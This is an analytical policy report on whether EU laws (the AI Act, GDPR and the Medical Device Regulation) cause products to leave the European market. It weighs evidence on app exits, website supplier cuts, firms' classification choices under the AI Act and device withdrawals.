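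Selling the product in pieces doesn't help the firm either. If it offers sorting, search and scoring as separate modules, the Commission would assess them together whenever their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. A module avoids this only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed the decision. The same approach applies to AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little human involvement. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a month before the draft appeared. They argue that the duties attached to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights are at stake, not on its internal design. They class an agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates as high-risk.

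A firm can take the matching engine out of the high-risk class by selling it to job seekers, but that means starting a new business rather than relabelling the product. Under the draft, a program that ranks vacancies for a job seeker falls outside the hiring category if it shares the results only with that person, because the employer has no control over it.

### The applicant ranker as a general assistant

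The firm tries again and calls its program a general assistant for office work. The sales page lists drafting letters, summarising reports and comparing documents, but not hiring, although the program will still rank applicants if a user asks.

A firm can't keep its assistant out of the high-risk class just by omitting hiring from the stated purpose. If it presents the system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. A vague description can therefore leave the firm worse off than a narrow one. The firm has to rule out recruitment clearly and concretely in every document, and its demonstrations can't show the assistant sorting CVs.

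Under Article 3(12), the provider specifies the intended purpose, so a provider could challenge this part of the draft by arguing that the Commission is treating foreseeable misuse as intended purpose. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

If the firm does exclude recruitment everywhere, the assistant falls outside the high-risk rules, because the Commission accepts that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose includes none of the listed uses. The code stays the same, including the part that ranks people, but the firm can't promote the assistant to recruiters.

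Some employers will find out anyway that the assistant can rank applicants. If they set it up to do so, they become its provider under Article 25. The Belgian retailer that bought the original ranker, for example, would then have to produce technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment for software it did not write.

Under the Omnibus, the original provider must give such a customer sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. Legislators also added fines for providers that do not cooperate. But a provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The sentence that excludes recruitment can therefore help keep the assistant out of the high-risk class and also free the firm from having to help customers who ignore the exclusion.

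Without that help, the retailer will struggle to comply. It may stop ranking applicants by machine, as the exclusion requires. Or it may quietly continue, in which case applicants face the same ranking as before and nobody has checked it for bias.

It is also unclear how much an employer has to do before it counts as changing a system's purpose. A company that builds its whole screening process on the assistant very probably has changed it, but a manager who pastes thirty CVs into the assistant one afternoon may not have. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

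### Which choices outsiders can see

The Act's public database of AI systems will record only some of these choices. The table applies the Commission's draft to systems that come to market after the hiring duties begin.

| Product and description | Legal result | Entry in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker, sold to recruiters as a ranker | High-risk | Full entry |
| Same ranker, sold as a document search tool | High-risk | Full entry |
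| Searchable CV database with the ranking removed | Listed use, but exempt | Short entry |
| General assistant without consistent limits on its use | High-risk | Full entry |
| General assistant with recruitment excluded in every document | Not high-risk | None |
| Vacancy ranking for job seekers only | Not high-risk | None |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring the short registration entry from providers that exempt themselves under Article 6(3). Legislators kept the requirement in the final Omnibus because they considered it still crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they cut two items from the form. A provider no longer has to summarise why it considers the system exempt or list the member states where the system is available. It still has to describe the intended purpose and name the condition it relies on for the exemption.

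A competitor or journalist will be able to see which exemption a firm has claimed, but not its reasoning. The provider must write that reasoning down before launch, including why the system does not profile people, and show it to national authorities on request. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to get around the rules, the authority can order corrections and impose a fine. *Red Teaming AI Policy* recommends that the EU consider having independent third parties assess the risks, since otherwise providers assess their own systems.

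Registration applies only to a provider that accepts its system is on the Annex III list and then claims an exemption. A provider that says its system has no listed purpose does not have to register it, and Article 6 does not require that provider to document an assessment. The database will therefore include a firm that says its hiring tool only does clerical work, but not one that says its product isn't a hiring tool. This gives firms that want to avoid attention a reason to deny the listed purpose rather than claim an exemption.

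Article 6 does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, so the database cannot yet show how many providers exempt themselves. Most systems that predate that date and remain unchanged will not appear in it even then. For now, outsiders can compare a provider's documents over time and test whether what a product does matches its stated purpose.

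## The case that the effects are smaller than they look

Products leave markets all the time, and some leave soon after a deadline for unrelated reasons. Sceptics accept that compliance costs money but doubt that this explains all the exits and delays that companies and some researchers attribute to EU laws.

Comparing forecasts made before the GDPR with what followed gives some support to the view that the effects are smaller than they look. A 2013 report by the consultancy Deloitte suggested that the law could cost Europe about 2.8 million jobs and 1.34% of GDP, and an advertising trade body warned that free online content could suffer. In *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?*, Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022) followed 909 news and media websites in the EU and the United States until November 2019, about eighteen months after the GDPR began to apply. Four EU sites and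 six US sites closed or stopped publishing. Compared with the US sites, the EU sites kept up their output of new content, although daily page views per visitor fell by about 0.09, from about two.

Without the US sites, those four closures could have looked like results of the GDPR. The study provides little evidence about small apps or foreign firms that stayed away from Europe. Survival is also a narrow measure, because a firm can lose income without closing. *Regulating Privacy Online* examined 1,084 online firms and found that the page views and revenue that Adobe's analytics software recorded from EU users fell by 12% after the GDPR. Part of that drop may come from visitors who refused tracking.

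An apparent exit can have at least five other explanations:

- The product was near the end of its life.
- A platform or another law acted at the same time.
- The product left briefly and came back.
- The firm announced an exit that it never carried out.
- Legislators wanted the product gone.

### Products near the end of their lives

Suppose about 80 products disappear from a market in an ordinary year, 130 in the year of a deadline, and 50 in the year after. Of the 130, about 80 would have gone anyway, and the low figure for the following year suggests that another 30 just left early. The lasting loss is therefore about 20 products, though a newspaper could truthfully report that 130 left in the year the law began to apply.

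Usage before exit helps identify products that were already failing. If an app had been losing users for a year and its developer had stopped updating it, the deadline probably affected only the month it was withdrawn. A small but steady number of users is harder to interpret, because under the cost argument, products with low sales would also leave first. The apps that disappeared around the start of the GDPR had a small market share, which fits both explanations.

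To separate withdrawals caused by a deadline from those that would have happened anyway, researchers need to compare the affected products with others of similar age and popularity in a market where the law does not apply. If both groups disappear at the same rate, the deadline probably made little difference.

A comparison group unaffected by the GDPR is hard to find, because the law protects people in the EU wherever the company is based. An American website might respond by changing its service for everyone. Lefrere and colleagues found that only 18.4% of the US sites that reduced tracking of EU visitors also reduced it for Americans. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* (2024) checked for the same problem using traffic. If websites with many EU users had imposed unpopular changes on all their visitors, their traffic from outside the EU should have fallen relative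 to other sites. It grew instead, which makes non-EU users a more credible comparison group, at least for studies of traffic.

### Another law or a platform in the same month

The AI Act's first bans applied from 2 February 2025. On 18 February, Apple began removing apps from its EU stores when developers had not supplied the contact details that another law, the Digital Services Act, requires of traders (heise online, *Missing retailer information*). The analytics firm Appfigures counted more than 135,000 removals, according to ProPakistani's *Apple Hits EU App Stores With the Biggest Mass Removal of Apps* (2025).

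A researcher with quarterly data on AI apps could easily mistake these removals for an effect of the AI Act. Daily data would show that they began sixteen days after the bans. The useful comparison is with apps in the same European store that contain no AI. If those apps were removed at the same rate as AI apps, the AI Act was not the cause. Comparing Europe with America would not separate the effects of the two laws, because both apply in the EU and neither applies in the US.

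Platforms also remove products under their own rules. Kollnig and Binns (2022) argue in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google's clean-up of old apps explains much of the fall in app numbers that Janßen and colleagues attribute to the GDPR.

A platform can also act before a law applies. The Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no dedicated "nudify" apps, which turn photos of clothed people into nude images, in Apple's or Google's stores. The EU's ban on AI systems that do this without the person's consent began to apply more than a year later, on 2 December 2026. Someone who first searched the stores after that date could wrongly credit the ban for the absence of these apps.

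### Exits that end

*A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) comes close to recording exits as they happened. It compared requests for the same web pages from London, Sofia and Frankfurt before and after the GDPR began to apply, and found 40 websites that now returned a notice reading "Blocked due to GDPR". The timing, the location and the stated reason all point to the law as the cause. But the study doesn't show how long the sites stayed closed to Europeans, because it checked them only twice.

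Studies that end soon after a deadline can overstate its lasting effect. *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, although an effect persisted among advertising suppliers.

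Withdrawn AI products can return. ChatGPT went offline in Italy in spring 2023 after the data protection authority intervened, and came back once OpenAI had introduced new privacy measures (Reuters, *OpenAI to stay in Europe, says CEO*, 2023). A regulator's order caused that exit, not a compliance deadline. Italians still lost the service for about a month, but a temporary loss is much smaller than a list of withdrawn products would suggest.

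### Blaming a law while bargaining over it

In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told journalists that it risked over-regulation and that leaving Europe was an option. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave (DW, 2023). He had also said he'd heard that legislators were going to pull the draft back. In The Decoder (2023), the German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky accused Altman of trying to push an agenda in individual countries.

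A firm can gain from such a warning even if it intends to stay. The maker of the applicant ranker expected €500,000 in profit from Europe and a compliance cost of €400,000, so it would comply. If a public threat to leave raises its chance of an exemption by ten percentage points, the threat is worth €40,000 on average and costs almost nothing to make. A firm with the same expected profit but compliance costs of €600,000 would leave, and it would make the same threat. Legislators who can't inspect either firm's accounts will struggle to tell which one is bluffing.

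Firms may keep bargaining after a law is passed if they think the deadline might move. In September 2025 a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told a parliamentary committee that an overall moratorium on the AI Act was "not on the table", according to Biometric Update. Two months later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, which gave firms that had kept complaining about the deadline reason to think it was worthwhile.

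Some warnings of withdrawal are risk disclosures rather than plans or threats. Meta told investors in an annual report that it would probably be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if it lost the legal means to transfer data (TechSpot, *Meta says it could shut down Facebook and Instagram in Europe*). In *Meta Is Absolutely Not Threatening to Leave Europe*, Meta vice president Reinisch (2022) replied that the company was identifying a business risk, as about 70 other companies had. This explanation is plausible because companies listed in the United States have to disclose material risks. Both services stayed in Europe.

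Apple's case is harder because the company did delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024, saying that the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, could force it to weaken privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the delay an open declaration that Apple knew it was disabling competition, according to Engadget's *EU competition chief jabs at Apple from both sides over AI delay*. In iMore's *EU says Apple withholding Apple Intelligence from the EU market is anti-competitive*, a commentator named Mueller said it was "not plausible" that Apple was trying to strong-arm the EU, and that the company was being cautious until it knew what the Commission expected.

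European users did go without the features, whether Apple was being cautious or bargaining. The motive affects what would end the delay, because a cautious firm needs guidance, while one that is bargaining wants a concession. But Apple blamed a competition law, so the delay is poor evidence about the AI Act.

### Why surveys of firms can mislead in both directions

Researchers who can't observe exits often ask firms about them. Suppose a law covering 200 firms forces 20 to close and leads nine of the other 180 to withdraw a product. The law has cost 29 firms, or 14.5%, at least one product. A survey of all 180 surviving firms would find only 5%, because the firms that closed can't answer.

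Now suppose only 60 of the surviving firms respond. All nine that withdrew a product take part because they care most about the subject, and another twelve say they plan to withdraw one but never do. The survey now reports that 35% of firms have withdrawn products or plan to.

Cost estimates based on firms' own answers have similar problems. *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations?*, a paper sent to the US Office of Management and Budget, argues that agencies often extrapolate from extremely small samples and that firms have an incentive to overstate the costs they report. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later assessments for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total costs was too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

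High cost forecasts support the sceptics less than they seem to. Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts were often too high because they overestimated how far a rule would cut emissions, so some of the expected benefits may have been missing too. Unbiased forecasts can also be too high most of the time. If nine rules cost €1 million each and a tenth costs €11 million, an agency that can't tell them apart in advance will forecast the average, €2 million, and be too high nine times out of ten.

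A product register avoids most of these problems. If it lists every product on sale before the deadline, researchers can check each one afterwards without relying on firms' memories or intentions. They can also identify announced exits that never happened.

The AI Act's database will do this only in part, since most older systems will be missing. CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* records that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and digital-rights groups such as Access Now campaigned to keep registration for providers that exempt themselves from the high-risk rules. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which about 40 groups signed, also objected to dropping the list of countries where each of these providers' exempted systems is available. The final Omnibus removed that list, so an entry won't show whether a provider has left one country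 and stayed in another.

### When legislators want a product gone

Some AI systems leave the market because a law was written to remove them. The clearest example in the AI Act is the ban on nudification systems, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Counting a closed nudification site as lost innovation would make little sense.

There have been few closures so far. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the ten most-visited sites still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They seem to have responded to the law mainly by asking users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo has consented. When Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, none rejected it because of its content, and eight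 started undressing the figure without payment.

The only site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Austria's Green party pointed out in a press release that Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban (Grüne, 2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but an application date may have little immediate effect, even on the law's intended targets, if nobody is ready to enforce it.

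The harder cases are products that might be safe but that nobody has checked. Many of the groups that opposed postponing the AI Act see the checks as protection people are owed. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, was the lead publisher of the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Forty-three organisations signed it, including BEUC and Amnesty International, as did legal scholars such as Karen Yeung and Mireille Hildebrandt. The signatories say there is no credible evidence that deregulation is necessary, and they hold industry mainly responsible for the late technical standards that firms cited as a reason for delay. Amnesty warns in a later letter that the Omnibus leaves people without timely protection from high-risk systems, such as AI in schools.

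On this view, a tool that ranks job applicants should not be on sale if its provider can't show that it treats men and women fairly. Withdrawing it benefits applicants, even if the provider and some employers see that as a loss.

The reply is that a fixed compliance cost removes products that earn too little, whether or not they are safe. Suppose a fair hiring tool would earn €300,000 in Europe and a biased one €2 million. Compliance costs €400,000 for each, and removing the bias costs another €200,000. The fair tool would earn less than compliance costs, so its maker leaves the market. If the assessment is thorough, the maker of the biased tool spends €600,000 to comply and fix it, and stays. Applicants gain from the repair but lose a good product. If the assessment is superficial, the biased tool stays on the market unchanged, and the law has removed only the fair one. That risk is greater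 for most Annex III systems, because providers assess their own products.

Evidence from the GDPR partly supports this reply. *Privacy and Market Concentration* found that websites that cut suppliers were more likely to keep the biggest ones, which mainly benefited Facebook and Google. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that the least popular 10% of websites had lost an average of 21% of their visits eighteen months after the law took effect. In *Before and after GDPR*, Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021) studied nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in how many contained third-party tracking. If the law had mainly driven out intrusive apps, tracking should have become clearly rarer among those that remained, though weak enforcement could also explain why tracking changed so little.

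Where a law requires certificates, the certifiers' records could help settle the dispute. A refused certificate suggests that a product failed on safety or performance, while a maker that never applied may have found the process too expensive.

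## Did apps and websites leave Europe because of the GDPR?

The GDPR doesn't require a certificate before a product goes on sale, so researchers have had to count the products that disappeared and then work out why. In the largest count, Janßen and colleagues reported that about a third of the apps in Google's Play Store left around the time the law began to apply, and that launches of new apps then fell by nearly half. Both changes happened, but the evidence that the GDPR caused them is stronger for the drop in launches than for the exits.

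### A million apps gone from Google's store

There is no complete public list of Play Store apps, so the researchers started from a partial one and looked up every app on it. They added the similar apps that the store suggested and repeated the process until the only additions were newly launched apps. They then checked every app once a quarter from July 2016 to October 2019, covering 4.1 million apps in total. They treated an app as having left after the last quarter in which they saw it.

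The store grew from 2.1 million apps in July 2016 to 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then shrank by almost a million, or 32%, during 2018. Until the third quarter of 2017, about 100,000 apps left each quarter. In the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, 600,000 left. Over the year around that date, 1.4 million apps left, about 1.1 million more than usual.

To show that the GDPR caused apps to leave, Janßen and colleagues looked for a group of apps that the law did not affect. They compared apps from EU developers with apps from developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. In the year after the GDPR began to apply, 42.1% of the EU apps left, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps from those six countries. The researchers conclude that the law affected apps worldwide, so no unaffected group exists. But exit rates would also be similar if the GDPR had made little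 difference and something else had affected the entire store.

The apps missing from the German version of the Play Store were also missing when the researchers repeated their search from the United States and several other countries. A developer who only wanted to avoid a European law could in principle have withdrawn the app in Europe and kept it elsewhere. Kollnig and Binns, in a response to the study published on a University of Oxford website, doubt that a European law would lead developers to remove apps worldwide, because Europe accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue. Some developers may still have deleted a barely used app everywhere because that was the simplest way to avoid legal risk.

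Without a control group, Janßen and colleagues rely on the timing and on what kind of apps left:

- Of the apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts, 29.7% left within a quarter. Of those that asked for none, 15.6% did.
- The apps that left had few users.
- Apps that sold extras inside the app, and so depended less on personal data for income, were less likely to leave.
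- Developers had updated the departing apps less often than the ones that stayed.

These patterns fit the GDPR, but they would also appear if Google had been clearing out intrusive and neglected apps.

The gap in the first pattern allows a rough estimate of the GDPR's share of the departures. About 4% of apps left in an ordinary quarter, so even apps without sensitive permissions were leaving at about four times the normal rate, although they were less exposed to a data protection law. If the same causes removed apps with sensitive permissions at the same rate, the GDPR would explain only the remaining 14 percentage points. About half of all apps asked for sensitive permissions, so the law would then account for roughly a third of that quarter's departures. The true share could be higher, because an app can collect personal data without special permissions, or lower, because Google was also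 acting against intrusive apps.

### Did Google remove them?

Quarterly data can't show whether an app disappeared in April or in June. Kollnig and Binns used daily counts from the analytics site AppBrain, which can. (Their page dates the first sudden drop to March 2019, but they describe it as coming before the GDPR applied, so they must mean 2018.)

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2017 | Google's deadline for apps that handle sensitive data to add a privacy policy |
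| 29 March 2018 | The Play Store loses 116,654 apps in one day |
| To the end of April 2018 | It loses about 500,000 more, then the number holds steady |
| 19 May 2018 | The number starts to fall again, by about 750,000 until October |
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR begins to apply |
| August 2018 | New apps must meet Google's updated technical requirement |
| November 2018 | Updates to existing apps must meet it too |

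About 45% of the net fall therefore came before 19 May, which doesn't fit well with the prediction that low-selling apps stay until the law applies. Tens of thousands of developers are unlikely to have chosen the same day to leave, though a few cautious ones may have left early. The drop on 29 March looks more like the result of a decision by Google or a change in how AppBrain counted apps. The GDPR is a much more plausible cause of the second fall than of the first.

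Kollnig and Binns believe that Google removed most of the missing apps. One of their two explanations is that Google announced a technical requirement in December 2017 and then deleted apps that developers hadn't updated in time. The announcement contradicts this. Cunningham (2017) wrote in Google's announcement, *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come*, that new apps and updates would have to target a recent version of Android, but that existing apps without updates were "unaffected". In a later Google post, Cunningham (2019) confirmed that users could still download such apps. The requirement also took effect in August 2018, too late to explain a fall in the spring.

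Kollnig and Binns's other explanation, stricter policing of low-quality and intrusive apps, has better support. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's privacy rules but set them aside because Google's deadline for privacy policies came a year before the GDPR applied. Kollnig and Binns reply that the number of apps barely changed in 2017, which suggests to them that Google did not carry out its purge until 2018. Google did become stricter that year. *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2018* (Ahn, 2019) reports that the company suspended over 66% more apps than the year before, and rejected or removed tens of thousands for breaking its rules on user data.

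Those figures don't obviously account for the 1.1 million extra exits. Google reported taking down more than 700,000 apps in 2017. If "suspended" and "taken down" mean the same thing, a 66% rise would bring the 2018 figure to about 1.16 million, an increase of 460,000, which is less than half of the extra exits. However, Google's totals probably include many apps that it removed within days, which a quarterly check would have missed. If Google shifted toward removing older apps in 2018, more of its removals would have shown up as exits.

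A clean-up by the platform can be large enough to explain a mass exit of apps. Android Authority (2025) reported that the Play Store shrank from about 3.4 million apps at the start of 2024 to 1.8 million in April 2025, after Google tightened its quality rules. In his Technology Policy Institute interview, Waldfogel accepted that some of the earlier exits came from Google's clean-up.

Apple's store seems to offer the missing comparison, since the GDPR applied there too. Kollnig and Binns found no sudden drop in the number of apps there. It had already fallen by about 8% before the law applied, and it fell by about 10% in the quarters afterwards. They argue that if the GDPR had made a third of the apps in Google's store unviable, the law should have hurt Apple's store as well.

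But Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once. An app that earns almost nothing can stay in Google's store forever, while an Apple developer has to decide every year whether the app is worth keeping. Apple had also been removing old apps, including many that would not run on its newer phones. *The Number of Apps in Apple's App Store Declined For the First* (Price, 2018) reported that Apple's store shrank in 2017 for the first time. By 2018 it therefore had fewer neglected apps left to lose, whether to a new law or a clean-up. The steadiness of Apple's store weakens the case that the GDPR drove apps out of Google's, but it doesn't show who removed them.

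The mass exit is therefore well documented, but its causes are unclear. The GDPR probably caused some of it, particularly after 19 May, and Google probably caused much of the rest. Kollnig and Binns think nobody can separate the two effects without removal data that only Google has.

### What developers remembered

In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed app developers in Germany and received about 650 usable answers. They report that one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

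The removals look milder in the appendix, where the one in seven (13.7%) are developers who took down at least one app temporarily, for example to adapt it to the new rules. Only 6.5% deleted an app completely, and 8.6%, nearer to one in twelve, held back a finished app.

Even the higher figures are far below a third of the market. The developers had published an average of 5.8 apps each, and 73% of all the apps they had ever published were still in the store. The other 27% included apps lost for any reason, in some cases over more than a decade. A third of the store could have left within a year only if the lost apps were mainly ones that Google removed or that belonged to developers who didn't answer the survey, such as those who had given up. The researchers note that their survey reached surviving developers and may understate the effects.

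Still, the answers are direct evidence that the GDPR led some developers to withdraw products. One developer wrote that they had removed several small apps because the legal situation was unclear and the risk was not worth taking. About 86% mentioned administrative burdens and 48% mentioned extra costs, although 61% also considered the law an effective way to protect data. Only 38% collected personally identifiable information, so the law placed fairly light duties on many of these developers.

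The survey is less informative about launches. It covered finished apps that developers held back, but a developer who expects high costs will usually drop the idea before building anything.

### The fall in new apps

Launches are harder to count than exits because the researchers found new apps only when Google suggested them. They saw 44% of apps in the quarter the apps launched. An app from August 2017 had two years to appear in their data, while one from August 2019 had a few weeks, so launches would seem to fall towards the end of the study even if the real number stayed the same.

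To correct for this, Janßen and colleagues compared groups of apps after equal periods. They estimated the equation

ln N = age effect + launch effect + error,

where N is the number of apps from a given launch quarter that they had seen by a given date. The age effect captures how a group seems to grow as its members come to light. The launch effect shows whether the group is unusually large or small for its age. For apps launched after the GDPR began to apply, this effect was −0.639 compared with earlier ones. Since e^−0.639 is about 0.528, the later groups were 47.2% smaller. The standard error of 0.148 makes a fall of anywhere between about 30% and 60% compatible with the data.

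AppBrain's figures for the Play Store also show launches dropping from about 200,000 a quarter to about 100,000. Launches in Apple's store fell by half over the same period. Google's policing can't explain the fall in Apple's store, so the evidence on launches is stronger than the evidence on exits.

The main problem is that launches began to fall in the middle of 2017, well before the GDPR applied. Until then, they had averaged about 200,000 a quarter on each platform. The researchers attribute the early decline to developers who anticipated the law, but their search of online forums found that developers did not discuss the GDPR until the beginning of 2018. Developers who hadn't heard of the law could not have held back apps because of it, so some other cause was probably at work in 2017, and it may have continued after the law applied.

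Google also made it harder to publish an app. Ahn reports that it rejected over 55% more submissions in 2018 than in 2017. Assuming the number of submissions stayed the same, a 55% rise could explain the entire 47.2% fall only if Google had rejected about 46% of submissions in 2017 and 72% in 2018. If it had rejected 20% in 2017, stricter review would have cut launches by about 14%. Google hasn't published its rejection rate, and developers can resubmit rejected apps, so review probably explains only part of the fall. The technical requirement of August 2018 probably added only a little work for an app written from scratch.

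Launches kept falling, to about 60,000 a quarter in 2020. This counts against the idea that developers had only been waiting for clarity, because in Stokey's model the delayed projects appear once the terms are known. A one-time rise in costs doesn't explain the decline very well either, since it should lower launches once, and they fell by another 40%. Google had tightened its review of new apps again in late 2019, and developers may also have been running out of easy ideas.

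The GDPR probably reduced app launches, since launches fell on two competing platforms and some developers say they held apps back. But 47.2% is the whole fall after May 2018, and how much of it the GDPR caused is unknown.

### How much users lost

Janßen and colleagues also estimated the loss of consumer surplus, the value people get from products beyond what they pay for them. They first estimated how easily users switch between apps, at 0.36 on a scale where 1 means that apps are perfect substitutes. They then randomly removed 47.2% of the apps available before the GDPR and calculated the resulting loss. Over 500 such draws, the average loss was 32%.

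This is a long-run forecast, not an observation from 2019. It assumes a market in which all the apps from before the GDPR have gone and only the smaller groups of later apps remain. Kollnig and Binns point out that downloads from the Play Store rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. That rise shows that users had not yet suffered much, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because the number of Android users was growing and most of the popular older apps were still there.

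The 32% also depends heavily on removing apps at random, which assumes that developers have no idea which apps will succeed. In support of this assumption, apps launched after the GDPR accounted for 45.3% less usage, relative to the number of Android users, than earlier apps had at the same age. That is almost the same as the fall in launches. However, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40.0%. Successful apps were a little more likely to survive, so developers must have had some idea which would succeed.

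To match those figures, the model needs a correlation of only 0.12 between the quality that developers expect and the quality they achieve. Yet this small amount of foresight cuts the estimated loss from 32% to 17.5%. Other assumptions matter as well:

| Assumption | Long-run loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Main estimate: launches fall by 47.2%, success is pure chance | 32% |
| Developers can predict success slightly | 17.5% |
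| Success is pure chance, but apps are much closer substitutes (0.75) | About 13% |
| Success is pure chance, and launches fall by a third | About 20% |

The last row shows how the dispute over causes affects the forecast. If the GDPR caused only part of the fall in launches, it caused only part of the loss.

This loss has to be weighed against any privacy users gained. The share of new apps that asked for a sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, partly because it had already been falling. Using other researchers' estimates of what people would pay to avoid such permissions, Janßen and colleagues value the improvement at between $1.13 and $11.25 per user a year, compared with a loss of $28.74 from missing apps. They have little confidence in the dollar value of the loss, though, because most apps are free and they had no good way to measure how users respond to price. According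 to a 2024 review, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, the evidence of harm from lost products comes from structural modelling, while empirical studies show that firms collected and used less data.

The app study doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. The website of Kesler, one of its four authors, still lists it as a working paper.

Falling investment is another possible sign of products that never appeared. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) summarises work by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman as showing that venture capital investment in EU technology firms fell when the GDPR arrived. This is consistent with fewer new products, but it can't confirm how much app launches fell. In the German survey, 39% of the developers built apps as a hobby, and few of them would have been looking for investors.

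### Websites that dropped their suppliers and took them back

*A Bestiary of Blocking* found 40 sites that returned a GDPR notice. These are clearer cases of withdrawal than any of the missing apps, but there is little sign that popular sites blocked Europeans in large numbers.

The full version of *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the supplier study by Johnson and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence. The researchers opened the homepages of the 2,000 most popular websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. Of the 27,303 sites in the final sample, 96.6% loaded just before the GDPR began to apply, 98.1% a week later and 96.7% at the end of the year. If many sites had cut off Europeans entirely, the share should have fallen. However, a page that contains only a blocking notice can still load,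 so the scans could have missed some closures. Half of the sites also had at least 97.9% of their visitors in the EU, so they could hardly have left.

These sites instead cut back on outside suppliers, which often receive visitors' personal data. A visitor's browser has to contact each supplier directly, so Johnson and colleagues could record the contacts automatically. They made one scan on 23 and 24 May 2018 and thirteen more by early December.

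The average site had 14.5 suppliers before the GDPR took effect on 25 May and 12.4 a week later. About three quarters of that drop happened between the first scan and the second, which began that day. The drop was far more sudden than any change in the app data, and the kinds of supplier that sites dropped also suggest that the GDPR caused it. Advertising suppliers, which regulators had criticised most, fell by 24%. The only group that grew was suppliers of privacy compliance tools.

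The study has no control group and only one scan from before the GDPR took effect, so its later results are less certain. By December the average number of suppliers was back to about 14.6. Supplier numbers had grown by about 6% in the year before the GDPR, and at that pace the average would have reached about 15 without the law, so the lasting effect may have been a reduction of 2% or 3%. Advertising suppliers were still 6% below their old level, while use of privacy compliance tools had more than doubled.

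Sites with a small share of EU visitors dropped more suppliers than sites with a large share or none. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because GDPR fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue. A site with a few European readers earns little from them but risks a fine based on all its revenue. Such sites would also have had the strongest reason to block Europeans.

Sites may have gone back to using more suppliers partly because they saw little enforcement. In a survey by the EU's central privacy body, 21 of 30 data protection authorities said they did not have enough staff, money or technical resources. Regulators published several reports criticising the industry's practices in the first years, but issued no fines over them until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over their use of cookies. The average site had returned to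 its old number of suppliers well before then.

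## Did the Medical Device Regulation remove devices from the European market?

Manufacturers have withdrawn some devices from the EU market. Nearly half of those in two surveys funded by the European Commission had stopped supplying at least one device to the EU since 2021, when the MDR began to apply. Most of them said the device didn't earn enough to justify the cost of getting it approved again. Nobody knows how many devices are gone, because the EU had no complete list of devices on sale before the law changed. The most worrying reports concern products for small groups of patients, such as newborns with heart defects.

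### What a device already on sale has to go through

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced directives from the 1990s that had lost much of their credibility by late 2011. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had for years filled breast implants with industrial silicone, which its notified body had never approved. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) also mentions problems with metal hip joints and surgical meshes. It attributes these failures partly to limited clinical data and weak supervision of notified bodies.

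Approvals under the old directives therefore don't carry over. For example, the manufacturer of a balloon catheter on sale since 1998 must write a new clinical evaluation to keep selling it after the transition. The evaluation needs data showing that the catheter is safe and works for its stated purposes. If the published studies and the manufacturer's own records are too weak, the manufacturer may have to run a new study.

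The manufacturer then applies to a notified body designated under the MDR. The notified body audits the firm's quality management system, meaning the way it designs, makes and monitors its products. For riskier devices, it also examines the product's technical file. The certificate lasts at most five years, with regular audits and safety reports during that time.

A long record of safe use helps manufacturers meet the evidence requirements but doesn't exempt them from the procedure, which some consider redundant for old devices. The MDR does relax some requirements for "well-established technologies" such as sutures and dental fillings. The list of these technologies has 12 entries, and the Commission has not yet extended it.

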